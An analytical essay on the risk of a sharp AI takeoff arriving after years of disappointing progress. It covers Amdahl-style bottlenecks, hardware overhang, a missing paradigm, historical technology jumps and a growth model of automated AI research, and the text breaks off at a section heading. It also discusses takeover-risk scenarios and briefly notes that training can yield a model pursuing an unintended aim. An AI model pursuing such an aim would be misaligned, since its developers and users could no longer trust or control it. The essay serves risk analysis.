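# Sudden AI takeoff after slow progress: little warning, little time for safety, and the race to be first

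## What a sharp takeoff is, and why a late one is a distinct worry

An AI *takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. A sharp takeoff lasts months or less. Researchers have argued about the possibility since the 1960s. One version of the worry is that AI progress will disappoint for years, and a sharp takeoff will then come late, after the world has stopped preparing for it.

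The leading AI systems of 2026 are large language models, programs that learn to predict text and can also write software, operate a computer and work through long tasks. Developers train a model by running enormous amounts of text through it and adjusting billions of internal numbers until its predictions are good. Later rounds of training reward useful answers and finished tasks. Training and running a model both take computing power ("compute"), which comes from data centres full of specialised chips. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. This is separate from making it capable, because training that rewards good-looking results can produce a model with some other aim.

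### How soon, and how fast

People often confuse a *timeline*, which is how long it takes until takeoff begins, with how fast takeoff then goes. *Not all short timelines are created equal*, an essay by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra on Planned Obsolescence, traces much of the present disagreement about AI risk to different views on how fast takeoff will go. She suspects that many people who are not very worried expect human-level AI within a few years but think it will change the physical world slowly.

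Cotra separates the two by fixing the timeline and varying the rest. She supposes that in 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of the scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics, and asks how many years of progress, at the old human pace, those fields then make in each calendar year. People who agree about 2028 could still give different answers. On the fast view, AI improves itself for some months while physical technology hardly moves, and then produces in months, weeks or days what would have taken people centuries. On the slow view, the feedback needs robots and chip factories as well as software, so the same change takes years. Cotra thinks most sceptics expect a modest speed-up, or only enough help to keep the old pace going.

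A long timeline can likewise go with either kind of takeoff, and lateness by itself does no harm. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* (2023), an essay meant to give the strongest case for OpenAI's strategy at the time, concedes that a late, slow takeoff would be better than an early, slow one, since people would have just as much time during takeoff and more before it. But waiting may change the takeoff. Chips may pile up in the meantime, so that a new algorithm could use a large stock of them at once (a hardware overhang). More companies and countries may have joined in, making an agreement to slow down harder to reach. Years of disappointment could also weaken whatever preparations people had made.

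### Short, discontinuous, unpredictable

"Fast takeoff" can mean that the change takes little time, that it contains a jump, or that nobody expects it. Each of these can occur without the others.

AI progress can be smooth and still very fast. If a measure of AI ability doubled every month, it would grow about 4,000-fold in a year without ever jumping, and anyone with a few months of data could forecast the next one. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares this sort of change to the face of Mount Everest, where every point is only a little higher than the one beside it but you still would not want to ski down. The essay discusses a model by the researcher Tom Davidson in which AI takes about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them, and becomes significantly superhuman within another year.

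A jump can happen without the other two properties. Suppose a ban on large training runs ends on a date everyone knows. Chips accumulate during the ban, and developers can use them all once it ends, so capabilities jump when expected. But if the jump covers only a small part of the distance from human-level AI to AI far beyond that level, the whole takeoff might still last decades.

The Industrial Revolution is an example of a change that was surprising but not sudden. Barnett (2020), in *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, notes that technology advanced much faster between 1800 and 1900 than in the century before, so someone extrapolating from the 1700s would have got the 1800s wrong. Yet the change took generations, with no single leap.

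Whether something counts as a jump also depends on what you plot. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, a page on the website If Anyone Builds It, illustrates this with a nuclear chain reaction. If each neutron leads on average to 0.99 new ones, almost none of an initial thousand are left after a thousand rounds. If the average is 1.01, there are about 21 million. The two averages are nearly the same, and a physicist who knew the average could have predicted the result. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, is a similar case. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a written debate about takeoff, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects an abrupt one, points out that AlphaGo added very little to earlier AI technology and still broke the trend in playing strength.

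The common technical definition of a discontinuity makes this more confusing. Katja Grace, whose work Barnett quotes, counts an advance as a discontinuity when it pushes some measure well above what past progress suggested, and she gives its size in years of past progress. Because this definition depends on a forecast, a smooth acceleration that nobody extrapolated correctly can count as a jump.

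The three properties cause different problems. A short takeoff leaves little time for safety work. A jump removes the intermediate systems that researchers could have practised on and might have used to help align the next generation. If the takeoff is a surprise, nobody will have started that work. "Sharp takeoff" refers only to duration, so a jump or a surprise has to be argued for separately.

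### What the definitions measure

The oldest statement of the idea comes from I. J. Good, a mathematician who had been chief statistician in Alan Turing's wartime codebreaking team. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good 1966, usually dated 1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, Good argued, such a machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. The first ultraintelligent machine would then be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

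Good's "unquestionably" is too strong. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, object that even if a machine does all the research, progress can still fail to explode, because new ideas may get harder to find or because some input the machine cannot supply may become a bottleneck. Good's argument shows that a feedback loop would exist, but not how strong it would be.

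Good gave no speeds, but the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) classifies takeoffs by how long AI takes to go from roughly human level to vastly exceeding the combined intellect of humanity. AI Impacts, a research group, summarizes his categories as slow (decades or centuries), moderate (months or years) and fast (minutes to days). A four-month takeoff would therefore be "moderate" in Bostrom's terms but sharp in the sense used above. The start and end of his interval are also hard to identify in practice, because AI may surpass people at some tasks long before others.

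Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, proposed in 2018 to measure takeoff by the growth of the world economy instead. He calls takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles, and likewise over eight years before two. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, compared with about 3% now, so even a slow takeoff in this sense would feel extraordinary.

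The test is useful because a statistician could apply it, but it can give odd results. Yudkowsky expects output to stay on trend until the world ends abruptly, because regulation and habit keep AI out of most of the economy. In his example, designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day does little good when the delays come from other steps. On his view, growth statistics would give no warning of the takeoff. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* gives the opposite case, in which AI develops gradually and still fails Christiano's test for slowness. For example, if the rest of the economy stays at 100 while AI's part starts at 0.01 and grows tenfold every year, total output is about 100 at the start, 110 after three years, 200 after four and 1,100 after five. The first one-year doubling begins soon after year three, when output has risen by only about an eighth since the start, so Christiano's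 test counts this as a fast takeoff even though AI's growth rate never changed.

Two papers from September 2026 define an intelligence explosion differently. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) define it in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* as a dramatic, AI-driven acceleration of AI progress, in which advances that would otherwise take years happen in months or less. The paper's more than twenty authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and senior figures at OpenAI and Anthropic. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time. For example, if the first doubling takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into two years.

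No real system could finish such a series. Chan and colleagues note that some problems have to be solved in order and that hardware can run only so fast. A burst that packed ten years of progress into six months and then leveled off would be an explosion in their sense but not in the stricter one, and it would still be enough to cause the trouble that worries people. Cunningham and colleagues have a term that comes closer, *self-sustaining acceleration*, for progress that keeps speeding up with no growth in outside inputs such as human researchers or chips. They add that it may last only briefly.

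From here on, "intelligence explosion" has the meaning Chan and colleagues give it, though they admit in a note that it is hard to say precisely which measurements would show that one had begun. An intelligence explosion is different from a sharp takeoff. An explosion could end before AI was far beyond human level, and a sharp takeoff could in principle come from one new idea that people had found without AI's help.

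### The argument, step by step

The case for fearing a late, sharp takeoff runs through five claims.

1. AI progress disappoints for years. The stall has to be long and broad enough to change what people expect, and it must not be a permanent ceiling. Tech Policy Press' *Future AI Progress Might Not Be Linear* judges that a plateau would probably be temporary, since growing compute and more efficient algorithms would at some point revive interest and profits.

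2. Attention and preparation lapse. The same article warns that plateaus encourage complacency among policymakers. But a stall also gives safety researchers extra years, so it is not enough to show that interest falls. The loss has to outweigh the gain.

3. A jump begins. This needs a mechanism that turns disappointing progress into very fast progress within months, such as a missing idea that arrives when plenty of chips are waiting for it, or AI systems that take over AI research. The mechanism should also explain why cruder versions do not appear years earlier and wake everyone up. Christiano thinks they would. Yudkowsky answers that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human brain's "tech" and nowhere near a tenth of the human impact on the world.

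4. The jump outruns safety work and institutions. AI could speed up safety research too, so the claim has to be that protection speeds up by less than danger does. Chan and colleagues give a case where this looks likely: AI might accelerate the design of viruses and vaccines alike, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to one recipient after another.

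5. The prospect of a decisive lead, one that would let its holder impose its will on everyone else, makes developers hurry. Belief is enough here, even if the lead would in fact leak away to rivals. What needs showing is that the belief changes conduct (shorter testing, say, or a release that should have waited) and that law, reputation and agreements fail to hold it back.

If each of the five claims had a 70% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true would be about 17%. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show that a five-part story can be unlikely even when every part sounds plausible. The general worry about a sharp takeoff doesn't depend on the first two claims, because a jump that outruns safety work is dangerous whether it follows a boom or a stall. A stall would add to the danger by leaving the world unprepared, and perhaps by letting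 more idle hardware accumulate. Developers could start rushing well before any jump, as soon as they think one is near.

The chain's opening claim, that AI progress is slow, is false as of late 2026. Chan and colleagues describe the progress of the last few years as "rapid but largely steady", AI systems write most of the code inside the companies that build them, and some tentative extrapolations have AI completing months-long AI research projects by mid-2028. The scenario therefore requires either that progress stall later or that some key ability stay missing while others advance quickly. A stall may still come. Forethought's *Broad Timelines* argues that informed people disagree too much for anyone to be confident of a narrow range of dates, and a wide range includes late ones. There are already hints of a missing ability. OpenAI's GPT-6 still fails some research debugging tasks that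 experienced people can finish in hours or days, and Chan and colleagues think AI could be superhuman in mathematics and hacking long before it is superhuman in general. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the feedback from AI into AI research is strengthening but is not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration. Nobody in such a world would be ignoring AI, so the complacency would have to be a settled belief that the one missing ability was still a long way off.

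## How progress can disappoint for years and then jump

The last research tasks that only people can do could hold AI back for years, as could a missing idea, and either obstacle could then disappear within months.

### The last bottleneck

If a research project takes 1,000 days, with one step following another, and AI learns to do half of the steps a thousand times faster, those steps will take half a day. The others will still take 500 days, so the project will go only about twice as fast.

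In general, if AI does a share f of the work s times faster, a project that used to take one unit of time now takes (1 − f) for the untouched part plus f/s for the rest. The overall speed-up is therefore

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law and use it to work out how much a program gains from extra processors. With s = 1,000 it gives:

| Share of the work sped up | Time a 1,000-day project now takes | Overall speed-up |
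|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500.5 days | about 2 times |
| 90% | 101 days | about 10 times |
| 99% | 11 days | about 91 times |
| 100% | 1 day | 1,000 times |

If the share of automated work rises steadily by ten percentage points a year, research goes twice as fast after five years as at the start, and ten times as fast after nine. In the tenth year it speeds up from 10 to 1,000 times the starting pace, but five weeks before that year ends it has only reached about 91 times. A chart of the automated share would show a straight line throughout, even though the pace of research rises gradually for years and then climbs almost vertically in the last few weeks.

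The sudden jump depends on s being very large, meaning that AI does its part of the work far faster than people. If AI were only ten times faster, automating 99% of the work would give a speed-up of 9.2 and automating all of it would give a speed-up of 10, so hardly anyone would notice when the last bottleneck was removed.

The situation in late 2026 looks a bit like the early part of this curve, since AI writes most of the code at AI companies but apparently hasn't set off a self-sustaining acceleration yet. A less dramatic explanation fits just as well, which is that AI is good at code but will stay mediocre at the rest of research for a long time. The formula can't be used to determine which explanation is true.

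It also leaves out that tasks differ in difficulty and that developers tend to automate the easy ones first. If each percentage point takes longer to automate than the one before, going from 99% to 100% could take years, and progress would speed up gradually instead of jumping.

When AI takes over the coding, programmers can help design experiments instead. Suppose a lab's staff start out spread evenly over the steps of a project, everyone moves to the steps that AI hasn't automated, and the remaining work divides perfectly among them. The project then runs 4 times as fast when half the steps are automated and about 92 times as fast at 90%, so most of the acceleration comes well before the last step is automated, and people see it coming. Real research lies somewhere between this case and one in which nobody changes tasks, because ten people can't interpret one experiment ten times as fast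 as one person can.

Some steps may never speed up much. An experiment that trains a model needs chips, and a thousand AI researchers sharing the same chips can't run a thousand times as many experiments. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* uses an economist's formula in which research needs both labour and computing power, and neither can fully replace the other. With one setting of that formula, even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress only about 30-fold. At that pace, ten years of progress would still fit into four months. Whether each advance would then speed up the next depends on the returns to research effort.

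However, *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report written mostly at Google DeepMind, notes that the tasks that still require humans would become economic bottlenecks, which would raise the pressure to automate them too. So developers might push hardest on the last few percent of tasks.

The bigger problem for the scenario is that progress would already be fast midway through a steady rise in automation. If research ran ten times as fast as before, the field would do a decade's work in a year. A steady rise explains why a change might end more abruptly than it began, but for years of disappointment to come first, the automated share of research has to stop rising.

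Suppose AI can do only 60% of research tasks for a decade because the other 40% all need one ability it lacks, such as picking up an unfamiliar subject on the job. Throughout that decade, research goes about 2.5 times as fast as it would without AI, and everyone gets used to it. If somebody then supplies the missing ability, AI can suddenly do all the remaining tasks, and the speed-up goes from 2.5 to 1,000 times. So bottlenecks produce a late jump most easily when they all come from a single missing idea.

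### A missing idea and a stock of waiting chips

The classic version of the missing-idea argument comes from *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (2010), by Carl Shulman, then at the Singularity Institute, an early AI-risk group, and the researcher Anders Sandberg. The paper starts from a forecast by several well-known AI researchers. They predicted that computers would cheaply exceed the processing power of the human brain within a few decades and that the right software would probably follow within another two decades, so human-level AI would probably exist before 2060.

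The step from hardware to software is the doubtful one. Sandberg's *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), a summary of the talk the two men gave, notes that computing power had grown a billionfold since 1970 and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, while machine intelligence had grown far less. Better hardware had helped with chess, computer vision and text processing, but better software often seemed to help more.

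AI research may consist largely of steps that have to happen in order. Someone has to have an insight, design an experiment, and wait for the result before going further. Ten thousand people working for one year probably can't do what a thousand people could do in ten years. If research works this way, progress will be slow and irregular no matter how many chips there are.

If hardware limits AI progress, researchers know roughly what to build and are waiting for a computer that can run it. The first human-level AI appears as soon as the richest project can afford such a computer, and running it takes the whole machine. The project has little computing power left to run more copies, so an intelligence explosion starts out no faster than the growth in hardware.

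If software is the limit, computers become powerful enough for AI and keep improving for years before anyone works out how to build it. Once someone does, the existing hardware can run a great many copies of the new AI, or a much larger or faster one. This surplus computing power is the hardware overhang, and it grows the longer the software takes. Sandberg concludes that an early takeoff would probably be gradual and a late one very sharp, and he finds it hard to make a coherent case for a late, gradual one. He also warns that a late, sharp takeoff would catch most societies unprepared.

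The size of the overhang would depend partly on whether investment continued during a stall. Genewein and colleagues estimate that computing power per dollar grows by a factor of about 1.5 a year, and that spending on hardware has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year over the last decade. If both trends continued through five years without a useful new idea, developers would be buying about 740 times as much computing power by the end. But a stall would probably scare off investors. If spending stayed flat and only the chips improved, developers would be buying about 8 times as much after five years and 58 times as much after ten. Disappointment would therefore make the overhang smaller, while also weakening everyone's preparations. Sandberg's summary, which relies on the steady improvement of chips known as Moore's law, leaves out this effect.

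The argument is also in some tension with itself. If research has to go one step at a time, and ten thousand people can't beat a thousand, then a million copies of an AI may not do much better, because they would all be waiting for the same experiment to finish. Raw speed would help more than numbers. Salamon (2011), another early case for a fast transition, argues that software can run on whatever hardware is available, so if software has been the bottleneck for AI, the hardware may be good enough to run it at far more than human speed. A mind that thinks a hundred times faster would get through the thinking between experiments a hundred times faster, but not the experiments themselves.

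The overhang helps only if the new algorithm uses the chips efficiently. If the first working version needs a thousand times as much computing power as a polished one, it might fill the data centres and leave little capacity for extra copies, much as in the hardware-limited case, until somebody made the algorithm more efficient.

### Language models as the wrong paradigm

In 2010 the missing idea could have been almost anything. Steven Byrnes, who works on making brain-like AI safe, has since been more specific. He thinks the missing idea is a whole *paradigm*, a basic approach to building AI, and that language models are the wrong one.

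Byrnes thinks the human cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, is more or less one learning algorithm repeated many times. He infers that the algorithm can't be very complicated, because human DNA contains only about 25,000 genes, which also have to specify the rest of the body. Yet this one design, without modification, enabled people to invent farming, computers and rockets. Neuroscientists don't know how it works, but the cortex is proof that such an algorithm is possible, and Byrnes expects somebody to find it or something like it.

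Byrnes argues that language models owe nearly all their power to imitating human text. This made them useful quickly, but it also makes them struggle where people haven't already written down the answer. He doesn't think any amount of computing power or extra training will ever let them found a company and build it up to a billion dollars a year in revenue without human help. One commenter objected that hardly any humans can do this either, but Byrnes had picked the example to show how much more capable AI could become, not to define human-level ability.

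Byrnes used to say that language models would "plateau", but in June 2026 he added a note to his *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective* (2023) withdrawing the word. He points out that chess programs show no sign of a plateau, since each version of the program Stockfish easily beats the one before, yet nobody expects a chess program to take over the world. Similarly, language models might keep getting better at some things and always remain bad at others, and the things they remain bad at might be the ones that matter.

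A stall of this kind wouldn't show on most charts of AI progress. The correction also makes the thesis harder to test, because no amount of progress in what language models already do well counts against it. Byrnes also withholds some of his reasons, saying in the same piece that if his ideas about what powerful AI requires are right, publishing them could bring it sooner. His position is consistent, but it leaves readers with the existence of the brain as the main evidence.

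In 2025 he guessed that one gaming graphics card would supply about enough computing power to train human-level AI of the new kind and to run it at human speed. Once the new paradigm did anything impressive, he thought, reaching superintelligence would take zero to 30 person-years of further research and zero to two calendar years. At the short end, a single training run might begin below human level and finish far above it. The chips in existence by then could run hundreds of millions of such systems. None of this requires AI to do AI research, though that could make the takeoff even faster. He thought the paradigm was probably 5 to 25 years away.

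*A 2032 Takeoff Story* shows what a late jump might look like. It is fiction, written over three Sundays by an author who calls it not very well researched and no longer endorses some details. AI companies spend the late 2020s selling products based on language models. By the end of 2028 the top four earn revenue equal to about 1% of world output, and by the early 2030s unemployment is at 7 or 8% and AI is the top social issue. In 2032 AI systems become superhuman programmers, and the story splits into two branches. In the fast branch, one more month of improvement automates all of AI research, the AI helps invent brain-like algorithms that need far less data, and superintelligence arrives within a few months. In the slow branch, the same step takes about 18 months because the new method has to learn from experience and runs short of data.

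The story also contains a smaller overhang. Robotics lags for years because there is too little training data. Once realistic simulated worlds supply the data in 2028, developers of robot software use computing power in ways already worked out for language models, and they close a hundredfold gap in about a year. Byrnes's version of the fast branch would differ, because he expects people to discover the new paradigm, with language models as one of their tools.

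### Would worse versions come first?

Christiano's main objection to predictions of such jumps is that profitable technologies usually appear first in worse versions. He expects someone to build a slightly less capable AI before anyone builds one that can transform the world. Even the weaker AI would be very valuable, so companies would sell it, spend heavily on improving it, and change the world considerably before the better version arrived. He doesn't see the leap from chimpanzees to humans as a strong counterexample, because chimpanzees didn't evolve to be useful, whereas companies are trying to make AI useful.

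His reasoning also applies to the overhang. A human-level AI could run faster, in more copies or on more chips, but developers could use the same advantages earlier to make up for whatever a weaker AI lacked. The spare hardware would then help them reach human level sooner, instead of sitting unused until afterward. This is a strong reply to Shulman and Sandberg, whose argument works best if the idea is all or nothing.

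Yudkowsky grants that there are always precursors but denies that you can learn much from them. In Yudkowsky and Christiano, he points out that an hour before the first self-sustaining nuclear reactor, there was an almost self-sustaining one that produced little power. The Wright brothers' prototypes weren't aeroplanes that flew 80% slower. He also asks where the cryptocurrency was that preceded Bitcoin with all but one of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. These examples show that a nearly finished design can be nearly useless, but not how often this happens, and Christiano's claim is about what usually happens.

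Byrnes concedes that very profitable technologies rarely arrive suddenly when they could have arrived many years earlier. His exceptions include wheels on suitcases, the original Bitcoin, a new shape of baseball bat in 2025 and, arguably, the nuclear chain reaction. He also notes the long-standing million-dollar prize for proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. Suitcases and baseball bats are weak support for his case, because nobody was spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year to improve them. The prize is a closer comparison, because many clever people have wanted to solve the problem and money alone couldn't buy the insight.

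Byrnes has a better explanation for why nobody would notice the worse versions. A new approach attracts money only when it does something that language models can't, and language models can do a lot. Until then it looks like one more academic niche. Because the new AI would learn for itself instead of copying people, most of the difficulty would be in getting it to do any useful intellectual work. Byrnes compares it to AlphaZero, which learned Go and chess by playing against itself. Once a lot of work has brought such a system to the level of a skilled human, very little more is needed to take it far beyond any human. He says anyone who expects a slow takeoff has to name something that would let the new AI become impressive and then keep it from becoming superhuman for years.

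Poor efficiency is a decent candidate. The finished algorithm might run on a gaming card, but the first version that works could easily need a thousand times more computing power. It would then appear in a large data centre, do some things well and others badly, and improve as engineers tuned it. Developers would certainly also try to combine it with language models, so that it could earn money while it was still weak. Byrnes doubts that this would work. He argues that someone who automatically repeated whatever they heard others say would learn less from it. But companies wouldn't need the combination to be elegant.

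Christiano's argument is more convincing for any new idea that can improve existing systems a little at a time. Byrnes's jump requires an idea that can't, and we can't tell from the brain whether the missing idea is of that kind. Their disagreement is smaller than it sounds, though, because even if tuning an inefficient first version took a year or two, giving some warning and some weaker systems to study, that would still be very little time to prepare for superhuman AI.

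### How often other technologies have jumped

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) gathered some data on how often technologies jump. It looked for technologies that might have advanced suddenly and collected historical figures for each, such as the pounds of cotton one person could clean in a day. It used Grace's definition of a discontinuity and measured the size of each one in years of past progress. For example, if a measure has been rising by two units a year and then goes from 600 to 800 over five years, it has made a hundred years' worth of progress at the old rate, so the advance came 95 years early. The researchers recorded every jump of more than 10 years and called those of more than 100 years large. They called a jump "robust" if they judged the old trend clear enough to rule out an ordinary fluctuation.

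Of the 38 trends examined, 20 had at least one jump equal to more than 10 years of progress at the previous rate, and 15 had at least one of more than 100 years. In total, 63 separate events produced 88 jumps, 39 of them large. Only ten events caused a jump that was both large and robust. Such jumps occurred in 32% of the trends and accounted for about 14% of total progress on average.

These rates are too high for technology in general, because the researchers picked trends they thought might contain jumps. They treat their results as a loose upper bound. *A prior for technological discontinuities*, a separate survey of 50 technologies, found 12 big jumps. If about a third of those passed AI Impacts' stricter test, as the survey supposes they might, the rate would be 8%. So jumps are unusual, but not rare enough to rule one out for AI on these grounds.

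*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) also covers AI. It reports that the strength of the best chess program rose so smoothly between 1984 and 2018 that a point just four years ahead of the trend stands out. AlexNet, the image-recognition program that helped start the current boom in neural networks in 2012, was also only a few years ahead of its trend, though that trend was just two years old. These results favour Christiano's view, but two measures of narrow skills are weak evidence about a change of paradigm.

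The causes of the ten clear jumps are more useful than their number. The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, averaged about four times the speed of the fastest liners. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 could fly at 30 miles an hour, about as fast as the record liner of 1909, but it couldn't fly 1,600 miles. Aeroplanes got faster every year without affecting the Atlantic record, and when their range became long enough, all those years of extra speed counted at once. This is a lot like the last bottleneck. Intercontinental missiles are an even clearer case, because a ballistic missile that is too slow doesn't cross the ocean at all. Grace points out that anyone watching the speed of rockets could have seen that jump coming.

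Superconductors, materials that carry electricity with no resistance, are the best example of progress held back by a missing idea. After their discovery in 1911, the highest known superconducting temperature rose by about 0.4 degrees a year, and physicists took a theory from 1957 to rule out anything above roughly 30 kelvin. In 1986 researchers found a superconducting ceramic, a kind of material nobody had expected to work. A related ceramic passed 90 kelvin the next year, and by 1988 the record was around 125. Both sides of the argument can use this example. Progress was slow for 75 years and then leapt, but a worse version came a year before the big jump, since the 1986 ceramic was only slightly ahead of the old trend.

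Nuclear weapons were the most dramatic case. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from half the power of TNT, weight for weight, to twice its power. The first atomic bombs were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. They relied on newly discovered physics and on a chain reaction that needs a minimum amount of material, but also on a programme that cost about $23 billion in 2018 money. They weren't clearly cheaper than ordinary explosives for the same effect. One commenter on *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* argues that the physics alone doesn't explain the suddenness, since much of the work lay in producing uranium and plutonium, but another disagrees. Outsiders might notice a new kind of AI if it similarly needed years of industrial construction, but they might not if it could run in existing data centres.

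Several of the other jumps happened because someone built something for which there was little need. The steamship *Great Eastern* seems to have weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, and it lost money for years. Germany's Paris Gun of 1918 could fire a shell 25 miles high, compared with a previous record of about one mile, but it was only accurate enough to hit a target the size of a city. Trends in product features, such as ship size, averaged 4.6 jumps each, compared with 0.7 for other measures. Perhaps trends are smoother where people are already trying hard to improve what is being measured, though Grace lists this as a question still to be checked. If so, this would again favour Christiano, since companies are trying very hard to improve AI.

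She also noticed that 15 of the 38 trends had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and that in 14 of those 15, at least one such change coincided with a jump. She calls this a quick observation, but if it holds up, a sudden leap in AI would be a reason to expect faster progress afterwards.

### Chips that already exist

Scott Alexander's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) is about people who think that AI needs a new paradigm and therefore see no need to worry yet. He estimates the wait using Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something has an even chance of lasting as long again as it already has. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, is nine years old, so the rule gives an even chance of something equally revolutionary within nine years and a one-in-four chance within three. For an advance as large as modern deep learning, which he dates to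 2010, the corresponding times are sixteen years and five. He thinks these estimates are probably too long, because the number of AI researchers has grown so fast.

He then argues that a new paradigm could become useful faster than the transformer did. ChatGPT came five years after the transformer, but developers spent most of that time building up to the necessary scale, which they now have. If somebody invents a new paradigm in 2030, any leading company willing to bet on it could quickly provide enough computing power to train a model the size of a human brain.

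Existing hardware strengthens the case for a jump. Christiano expects people to see worse versions first, and a slow build-up of hardware is one thing that would give them time to do so. If the hardware is already there, a promising small experiment could lead to an enormous training run within months. This could happen even if the first version is inefficient, provided a developer is willing to move chips from language models to run it.

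But Astral Codex Ten then argues that progress would continue at about the old rate. Alexander says past paradigms were useful because they let developers keep turning more computing power into better results after an older method had stopped doing so. If language models stopped improving, companies would spend a few confused months trying out proposals they already had. One would work, and progress would resume from where it had stopped, with no long stall or later burst. Genewein and colleagues give this some support by attributing efficiency gains in AI algorithms largely to many incremental changes that add up, and much less to a few breakthroughs like the transformer.

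A few months of confusion will be enough only if the right idea is already on somebody's list. If it isn't, money may not produce it quickly, and the chips will sit idle or keep running language models until someone thinks of it. Alexander's own rule, which gives a one-in-four chance of a new transformer-sized idea within three years, also gives a one-in-four chance that it takes more than 27 years.

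## How AI-run research could compress years into months

A single new idea can improve AI once, but progress will keep accelerating only if each improvement helps produce the next. AI R&D automation, in which AI systems do the research and engineering that produces better AI systems, could create this feedback loop. If better algorithms, data and training are enough to drive the loop while the stock of chips stays roughly fixed, the result would be a software-driven intelligence explosion.

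Chan and colleagues concentrate on this kind because a developer can use an improved model almost immediately, whereas getting factories ready to make better chips usually takes years. They also estimate how many AI researchers existing chips could run. OpenAI alone can generate about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day. On one set of AI research tasks, models produced about half a million tokens in runs of up to eight hours, roughly a person's working day. At that rate, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, or anywhere from 2 million to 200 million if the half-million figure is off by a factor of ten. Leading AI companies now employ thousands. The estimate assumes that an AI as good as an expert would need no more computing power than today's models.

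Twenty million researchers might still make no progress if the remaining ideas were hard enough to find. In the standard growth model, adding researchers speeds up progress, while ideas becoming harder to find slows it down.

### The growth model

The model comes from the economics of innovation. Let A stand for the quality of AI software and E for the amount of research labour, human or artificial. Then A grows at the rate

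dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

The exponent λ measures the return to more labour. Doubling the labour doubles the pace if λ is 1, but raises it by only about 40% if λ is 0.5, because people duplicate each other's work or get in each other's way. The exponent β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. With the same staff, every doubling of A divides the percentage growth rate by 2^β. Fields such as computer hardware, farming and drug development have needed more and more researchers to maintain the same rate of progress.

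Full automation changes where the labour comes from. Suppose A measures how efficiently an AI runs. When A doubles, the same chips can run twice as many automated researchers, so E doubles too. In symbols, E = kA for some constant k, and substituting this into the first equation gives

dA/dt = c × A^(1+λ−β)

where c = k^λ. Dividing by A gives the percentage growth rate, c × A^(λ−β), which rises along with A only if λ is larger than β. Economists usually state this condition with the ratio r = λ/β, the returns to research effort. If r is below 1, progress fades. If it is exactly 1, progress continues at a steady percentage rate, and if it is above 1, progress speeds up for as long as r stays there. It can't stay there forever, because AI will eventually run into physical limits.

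A could instead measure how little computing power it takes to train a model of a given ability. Improving A would then produce better researchers rather than more of them. Chan and colleagues get the same equation by assuming that a model's usefulness rises in proportion to A, which they admit is questionable. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord points out that a model based on running efficiency describes an explosion of labour. He treats it as a sort of lower bound, since AI could also work on making itself smarter whenever that was more effective.

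Chan and colleagues model how fast the loop might go using average estimates from three fields of AI research, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. When software quality doubles, the workforce doubles, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^1.40, or about 2.64. The remaining ideas are also harder to find, which divides the growth rate by 2^1.01, or about 2.01. Growth becomes 1.31 times as fast, so the next doubling takes about 76% as long. Chan and colleagues assume the first doubling takes 4.5 months because that is about how often better software currently halves the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability.

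| Doublings completed | Length of the latest one | Total time | Software quality | Pace compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 2 times | 1.3 times |
| 3 | 2.6 months | 10.5 months | 8 times | 2.2 times |
| 5 | 1.5 months | 14 months | 32 times | 3.9 times |
| 7 | 26 days | 16 months | 128 times | 6.6 times |
| 9 | 15 days | 17 months | 512 times | 11 times |

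Nine doublings take 4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) / (1 − 0.76), or about 17 months. By then progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start, so a year of progress at the original pace takes about five weeks. Most of the acceleration comes late. After ten months the pace has only about doubled, while the last three doublings together take two months. If nothing interfered, the formula would reach infinity around month 19.

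The calculation starts from today's pace, so it leaves out any jump from suddenly replacing thousands of researchers with millions. It also leaves out limits on chips and data, which would slow progress.

The value of λ is also questionable. At 1.40, doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, as if researchers never duplicated each other's work and each became more productive as their number grew. Ord takes λ to be at most 1, as does Tadepalli (2026) in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. If r stays the same but λ is 1, β must be about 0.72, and reaching ten times the starting pace takes about 23 months instead of 17. That is still very fast, but the difference shows that r alone doesn't determine the speed.

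### How large r might be

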